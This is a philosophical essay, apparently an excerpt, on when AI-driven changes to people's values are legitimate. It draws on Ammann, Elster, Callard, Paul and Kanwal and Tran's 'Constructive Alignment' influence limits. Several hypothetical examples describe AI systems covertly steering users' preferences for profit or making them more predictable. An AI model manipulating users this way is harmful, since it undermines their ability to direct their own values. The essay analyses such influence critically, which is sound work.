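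Daniel and Elsa end up with the same taste, so if something went wrong in Elsa's case, it wasn't the taste. Ammann concludes that legitimacy depends on the process, much as political philosophers may call a government legitimate because of how it gained power, whatever they think of its policies. A change of values also changes the standard by which the person judges the result, so Elsa would say that her love of jazz is a good thing. Testing the process avoids this problem.

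Ammann's criterion is self-determination, meaning how far people direct the change themselves and whether they can still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up after the second concert. Elsa may have chosen her first visits to the cult freely, but the cult then undermined her ability to reconsider.

Ammann considers the change in a third character, Finley, neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. A recommender system shows Finley many videos about the joys of jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed, goes to concerts and reads books about it. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley hadn't set out to appreciate jazz. The company behind the system chose the videos largely for its own profit, and such platforms can make it harder to stop watching by encouraging compulsive viewing.

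The woman with the planning assistant resembles Finley. She started her list for her own reasons and could have deleted it at any time, but she never set out to become someone who judges a weekend by how much she gets done.

Sharma and colleagues drew a similar line when they used Claude models to look for distorted value judgments in conversations. They told the models not to count cases where the AI helped users articulate a value they already held, or where users changed their view because the AI corrected a factual mistake. Neither exception covers Finley, who had no earlier love of jazz to discover and no false belief about it to correct.

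### Causing change and blocking it

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann builds her argument on three premises:

1. Human values can change.
2. Some changes of values are legitimate and others are not.
3. AI systems can affect how people's values change, and are becoming more able to do so.

She infers that developers have to avoid both causing illegitimate changes and blocking legitimate ones. The third premise is still a prediction when applied to lasting values.

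To explain how AI could cause illegitimate changes, Ammann uses the concept of performative power, which Hardt and colleagues introduced to measure how far a company can change people's behaviour through an algorithm. A company with a lot of this power can improve its predictions by making people easier to predict, while one with little can only predict what they will do. Suppose a man chooses equally often among five dinners, so an assistant that always suggests a burger is right one time in five. If its suggestions get him into the habit of eating burgers every night, it will always be right, but he will have lost his taste for the other four dinners.

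Making people predictable isn't always the most profitable strategy, though. A recommender that picks whatever is most likely to get a click now may promote clickbait, which can make users' later behaviour harder to predict. A system can also influence people by accident, without its objective rewarding that influence. Ammann's criterion applies whether the influence is rewarded or accidental, since the man has equally little control over the change.

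Blocking a change in values can also harm people, though this is less obvious. Ammann points out that most people would call a society authoritarian if it stopped its members from taking up pursuits that might change them. She also cites John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, and so have reason to protect their freedom to change their minds. An AI system can restrict this freedom without forbidding anything, for example through value collapse or by recommending only what someone already likes. By Ammann's standard, it is therefore not enough for a developer to build a system that leaves everyone's tastes as they are.

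### The fox and the grapes

In *Sour Grapes*, the political theorist Jon Elster (1983) describes one way people's preferences can change without their noticing. He uses the fable of a hungry fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if it has adjusted in this way to the available options. He uses the fox to challenge utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't have them, but by the utilitarians' standard he loses nothing by going without them.

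Elster objects to only some of the ways people come to want what they can get. A Buddhist may know that the grapes are out of reach and deliberately train himself not to want them, which Elster calls character planning. The fox, by contrast, isn't aware of the process that changes his mind.

If the assistant never leaves room for a long lunch, and the woman starts saying that lunches with her sister drag anyway, her preference for packed weekends may be adaptive. If she knows her new job leaves her little free time and decides to learn to enjoy busy Saturdays, she is planning her character. She could try to find out which by keeping a few Saturdays free for lunch with her sister. If she enjoys the lunches as much as ever, she may have dismissed them only because they weren't available. Elster's account fits less well if the assistant offers her a free Saturday every week and she keeps turning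 it down.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never properly explains what is wrong with the fox's change of mind. Colburn's answer is that the influence is covert, meaning that it explains the preference only as long as the person is unaware of it. The problem can't just be that the process is unconscious, because people also become hungry without deciding to. In his example, a cinema inserts single frames of ice cream into a film, and people in the audience think they want ice cream because it is delicious. If they learned about the frames, they would either find their own reasons for wanting it or regard the desire as an unwelcome craving. In either case, the frames alone would no longer explain a sincere preference.

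This test would detect an assistant that pretended its plans were the woman's own ideas, if she would drop the plans on learning the truth. It would not detect the influence of a template with nine lines for every Saturday, because a person can know all about the template and still get into the habit of filling it. Colburn presents freedom from covert influence as necessary for deciding for oneself, and leaves open whether it is enough.

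### Working towards a value and leaping into one

Daniel had a reason to listen to jazz before he could appreciate it. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls such reasons proleptic, meaning that they are provisional and rest on an incomplete grasp of something good. A person who wants to become a wine connoisseur but can't yet taste what connoisseurs taste has reasons of this kind. Callard calls the process of learning to value something in this way aspiration. In her chapter *The Problem of Self-Creation*, the aspirant struggles to stay interested and keeps trying to get it right without knowing exactly what that would involve. Callard describes the aspirant as "a cause of herself" because the change in her values is her own work.

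People can aspire to an optimized life. A man who has lost two flats because he forgot to pay the rent may sense something good about order, and use an assistant every day to learn to live that way. On Callard's account, his new love of lists could be as much his own as Daniel's love of jazz. The woman's wouldn't be, because she drifted into it. But the assistant could do so much of the work that little of the man's change is his own. It matters whether he tries out routines and judges for himself whether they suit him, or only follows instructions.

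But requiring aspiration for legitimacy would be too strict. A man may come to love his stepdaughter without ever trying to, and few people would call that illegitimate. The woman didn't aspire to her new values, which is a reason to look more closely at how she acquired them but doesn't prove that something went wrong.

L. A. Paul's work raises doubts about whether people can agree in advance to a change of values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Transformative Experience* describes her account of experiences that both teach people something they couldn't otherwise have known and change their core preferences. Her main example is becoming a parent. People deciding whether to have a child don't know what it will be like for them or what they will care about afterwards, so they can't choose by comparing how much they would value each life. Paul suggests that they ask instead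 whether they want to discover who they would become.

Critics reply that people can learn a lot beforehand, for instance by looking after a much younger sibling. This seems even more plausible for planning weekends. In January the woman could have talked to colleagues who plan every hour, or tried it herself for a month. Still, if living that way for years is transformative, no disclosure could have been complete. The company could have warned her that she might come to enjoy tasks more and lunches less, but it couldn't have told her what it would be like to feel that way.

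Paul's advice also requires a moment of choice, which may not exist when change is gradual. Two people might have coffee, then dinner, and decades later share a life that neither could have imagined at the start. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommends making big decisions in reversible steps, as couples do when they live together before marrying. An assistant could take this approach by planning one weekend a month at first and then asking the woman whether she wants more.

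### Whether final values should ever change

A common objection is that people's real values shouldn't change at all. On this view, the only values that change are instrumental ones, which people hold for the sake of something else. A man who wants a yellow box because he thinks it contains chocolates will lose interest when he learns it is empty, but he will like chocolate as much as before. A change in what he ultimately wants would be a loss by his present standards, because his later self would pursue something else.

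Ammann agrees that the yellow box isn't an example of a real change of values, but doubts that the same is true of every apparent change. Suppose Garry comes to love poetry. The explanation that he has always valued pleasure and has found a new source of it doesn't help to predict what he will care about, because it could equally be given if he had come to love jazz or boxing. It also leaves out what he finds marvellous in a poem, which is what might lead a friend to read one.

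She also argues that people sometimes face situations about which they have no values yet. Reliable contraception, for example, raised questions about sex and marriage that earlier generations never had to answer. People had to develop new values or refine old ones, and often they could reasonably have done so in more than one way.

Defenders of fixed values can reply that the fixed values are very general and include some about how a person's other values should change. This may be true, but it brings their view close to Ammann's. If a person's deepest value is that her other values should change only in ways she directs, an assistant that respects it needs a way to tell which changes she is directing.

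### When a person ties her own hands

Ammann's criterion gives conflicting answers when people deliberately limit their own ability to change course. In a well-known thought experiment, a peaceful man is offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% more like a murderer. He could accept one pill, but each pill makes the next more tempting, so he might first sign a contract that forbids him to take a second. The contract seems self-determined because he chose it, but it stops his later self from changing course. His later self may object to the contract, and he will have knowingly caused that disagreement.

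For example, a woman might ask an AI assistant in January to lock her calendar for a year so that she can't cancel her trips to the gym. If she wants to visit her sister instead in June, unlocking the calendar would override the plan she made, but refusing would take away her ability to reconsider.

A change can also be acceptable even if nobody can stop it halfway. Someone crossing a hanging bridge may have to keep walking because stopping in the middle is dangerous, yet be glad of the crossing both before and after. Ammann accepts that her criterion will sometimes rule out good changes, because she thinks giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes. The criterion would, for example, forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless the process secured legitimacy for each person.

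The title of an earlier book by Elster, *Ulysses and the Sirens*, suggests a partial solution. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast until the ship had passed the Sirens, so that he could hear them without steering towards them. An assistant could likewise lock the calendar for one weekend at a time. This limits how long either self can overrule the other, though it doesn't settle which has authority.

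### The regress of endorsement

A person's approval on reflection may not be enough to make a change legitimate, though many people would say it is. The woman may approve of packed weekends only because her year with the assistant has led her to admire people who get a lot done. To judge that admiration she needs a further standard, which the assistant may also have influenced. Philosophers call this a regress, because the same question arises about each new standard.

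Colburn discusses an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman that shows why the regress matters. A woman has grown up believing that she should obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires. If acting freely meant following her higher-order wish, she would be acting freely by suppressing her reluctance. Friedman thinks she may be freer if she acts on the reluctance and questions the wish, which came from her upbringing. Similarly, someone who still enjoys a slow lunch but feels guilty about it shouldn't assume that the guilt is justified.

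Harry Frankfurt, who developed the theory of higher-order desires, tried to stop the regress by appealing first to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to her satisfaction with her motives, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*. By satisfaction he means that she feels no restlessness or resistance about them. But this doesn't help with Elsa, who may feel no resistance because the cult changed her so thoroughly.

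*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts structural theories like Frankfurt's, which look at how a person's desires fit together, with procedural theories like Gerald Dworkin's. Dworkin also requires that the person's reflection be free of influences that subvert it, such as hypnosis. This rules out Elsa's case, but the theory still needs a way to tell which influences subvert reflection and which improve it. Sarah Buss and Peter Railton have argued that the regress is a reason to stop explaining autonomy through endorsement or deliberation. *Autonomy, Regress, and Manipulation* defends the role of deliberation against them, and traces a person's autonomy to her nature as a being who can reflect rationally.

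A similar difficulty affects nudges, which steer people towards a choice while leaving them free to choose otherwise, as when a pension scheme enrols employees unless they opt out. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend nudges that make people better off "as judged by themselves". This test works fairly well when people's tastes stay the same. But if a series of nudges turned the woman into someone who loves packed weekends, her approval would rest on tastes that the nudges had helped to create.

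### What Constructive Alignment would control

*Constructive Alignment*, the 2026 paper by Kanwal and Tran, doesn't try to find one version of the person whose approval settles the matter. The paper treats alignment as a control problem, in which designers set limits on the path a person's preferences take over time. Because the path runs through several layers of preference, a system could improve one and damage another:

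- *Short-term wants* concern comfort, pleasure and relief, such as staying on the sofa.
- *Instrumental goals* are means to an outcome, such as clearing the garage in order to sell the house.
- *Identity* consists of lasting commitments, such as being a sister who turns up.
- *Values* are the most abstract layer, and include security, achievement and benevolence.

Kanwal and Tran place five conditions, which they call meta-preferences, on how a system may try to improve a person's well-being.

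| Condition | What it requires | A possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the layers stays below a limit | How often two layers rank the same options in opposite orders |
| Reflective endorsement | The person doesn't much regret the whole course of events at the end | Whether she would then prefer another course that was available |
| Bounded influence | The system shifts her preferences only so far | The gap between her preferences and those she would have had under a baseline |
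| Epistemic integrity | The system doesn't make her factual beliefs less accurate | The error in her forecasts, compared with what happened |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open | How much her own actions affect what can happen next |

Bounded influence comes closest to a direct limit on manipulation. Let $\Delta(t)$ be the distance at time $t$ between the preferences a person can be expected to have with the system and those she would have under the baseline. The condition is

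$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta(t)\le B\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta(t)\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{for all }t,$$

where $B$ is a budget for influence over the whole period and $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest gap allowed at any moment.

Suppose the budget is 6 and the system checks once a month. An assistant that permanently raises the woman's rating of packed weekends by half a point uses up the budget in 12 months. Another raises her rating by 3 points for two months, perhaps to sell her something, and then lets it fall back. This also uses 6, so it is allowed if $\delta_{\max}$ is at least 3. The formula can therefore rule out a small lasting change while allowing a large temporary one. Kanwal and Tran intend $\delta_{\max}$ to limit the speed of change, but it limits the size of the gap, whether it opened overnight or over several years.

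An AI that taught Daniel to love jazz for the rest of his life would eventually exceed any fixed budget, unless the baseline already included a similar change. Kanwal and Tran allow for this by suggesting that in education, for instance, the right comparison may be with a human tutor rather than with no help. But the choice of baseline then largely determines which changes count as excessive.

Epistemic integrity applies to every factual belief that influences a person's preferences. If $\mathcal{E}(b_t)$ is the error in such a belief at time $t$, the system must satisfy

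$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{E}(b_{t+1})\big]\le\mathcal{E}(b_t).$$

Under this condition, a system's influence must not be expected to make a person's factual beliefs less accurate. In earlier research, Kanwal and Tran found that students' preferences about how to learn changed when they gave up mistaken theories of learning. The condition doesn't depend on the person's approval, so it rules out persuading Bob of false conspiracy theories, however much he later enjoys them. But it doesn't cover moral disagreements, and a system can also mislead with true statements. An assistant that mentions every finished task and never a missed lunch may leave all the woman's factual beliefs accurate and still mislead her.

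Empowerment addresses Ammann's worry about blocking legitimate changes, because the options a system should keep open include developing different tastes. Kanwal and Tran give no formula for empowerment. None of the five conditions directly concerns whether the person directed the change herself, which was the main difference between Daniel and Elsa. If both end up content and well informed, only empowerment and bounded influence could easily distinguish their cases, and bounded influence might do so only if the baseline already included Daniel's concerts.

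### Who sets the limits

Kanwal and Tran leave the limits, the measures and the baseline open, and say that each choice involves moral commitments. If AI companies set the limits, those that profit from frequent use would have a reason to choose generous ones. They could also choose a baseline in which people already use a lot of AI, which would make their product's influence look small. A regulator would be more independent, but a single limit for everyone would treat a teenager who confides in a chatbot every night the same as an accountant who uses one for spreadsheets. Kanwal and Tran think the requirements should grow with a system's influence. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) similarly argues that the more a system can shape preferences, the stronger the case for disclosure, reversibility, ways to contest its influence and measures of well-being that don't rely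 on what people choose or buy.

Users have the strongest claim to decide how an assistant may influence their values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* compares a person who claims authority over part of her life to a group that rejects outside rule. In both cases, others' power there is illegitimate unless the person or group has authorized it. But limits that a user sets on the assistant's influence in January still bind her in December, and by then the assistant may have influenced any new limits she would choose. A company could reduce this problem by letting her tighten the limits at once but making her wait a month to loosen them.

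Strict limits on influence can also be harmful. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a comparison with no intervention is unsuitable when a person's current path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. An assistant could stay within its limit and still fail a man who was drinking himself to death, because it barely influenced him.

### Can anything stop the regress?

To judge her assistant, the woman needs a standard that the assistant hasn't influenced, though her parents, her job and her friends may have shaped it to any degree. The regress seems endless because it seems to require a standard that nothing has influenced, and no such standard exists. Whether she can find one free of the assistant's influence is partly a practical question.

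One possibility is to make the influence reversible. The woman could stop using the assistant for a month and ask herself what she wants from a weekend. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomized study in which people lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US election. They followed the news less, became less polarized and reported higher well-being, so some effects of a technology fade when people stop using it. If the woman's taste for packed weekends faded too, the assistant had probably been sustaining it. If it lasted, she might have made it her own, or the habit might have outlasted its cause, just as Elsa might still love jazz a year after leaving the cult.

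A lasting change isn't necessarily suspicious; learning to read, for example, is permanent. But the woman should be able to stop using the assistant at any point and still plan a weekend without help. A gradual change, however, may not give her a reason to stop. A rise of four points over a year averages less than 0.08 points a week, which is too little to notice. It would help if she had written down in January what she thought made a good weekend. The assistant couldn't have influenced that note, though she should treat it as evidence of how she has changed rather than as an instruction to change back.

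Varied influences could help in a different way. If the woman's sister, a colleague and a novel each push her judgment of her weekends in a different direction, no single influence controls the standard she uses. But the influences have to be independent, so a colleague who gets all his advice from the same assistant adds little variety.

She could also ask people who use AI less. They may notice that she has stopped mentioning her sister, or that she now apologizes for resting. But they can better judge how her values changed than whether the new ones are good. Daniel's old friends may still find jazz boring, but this doesn't show that anyone manipulated him. They can say whether he knew what he was getting into, heard other views and could have stopped. People who avoid AI may also differ from its users in age, income or attitude to technology, and even they may have absorbed its influence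 from others.

These checks work best together, because an assistant that has influenced the woman's taste is less likely to have influenced her January note and her sister's opinion as well. Suppose she takes a month off, rereads the note, argues with her sister and still wants nine tasks on a Saturday. A sceptic could say the assistant had influenced how she read the note and judged the argument. The sceptic could also say that a man's parents had influenced his love of the sea, yet few people would tell him he doesn't really love it.
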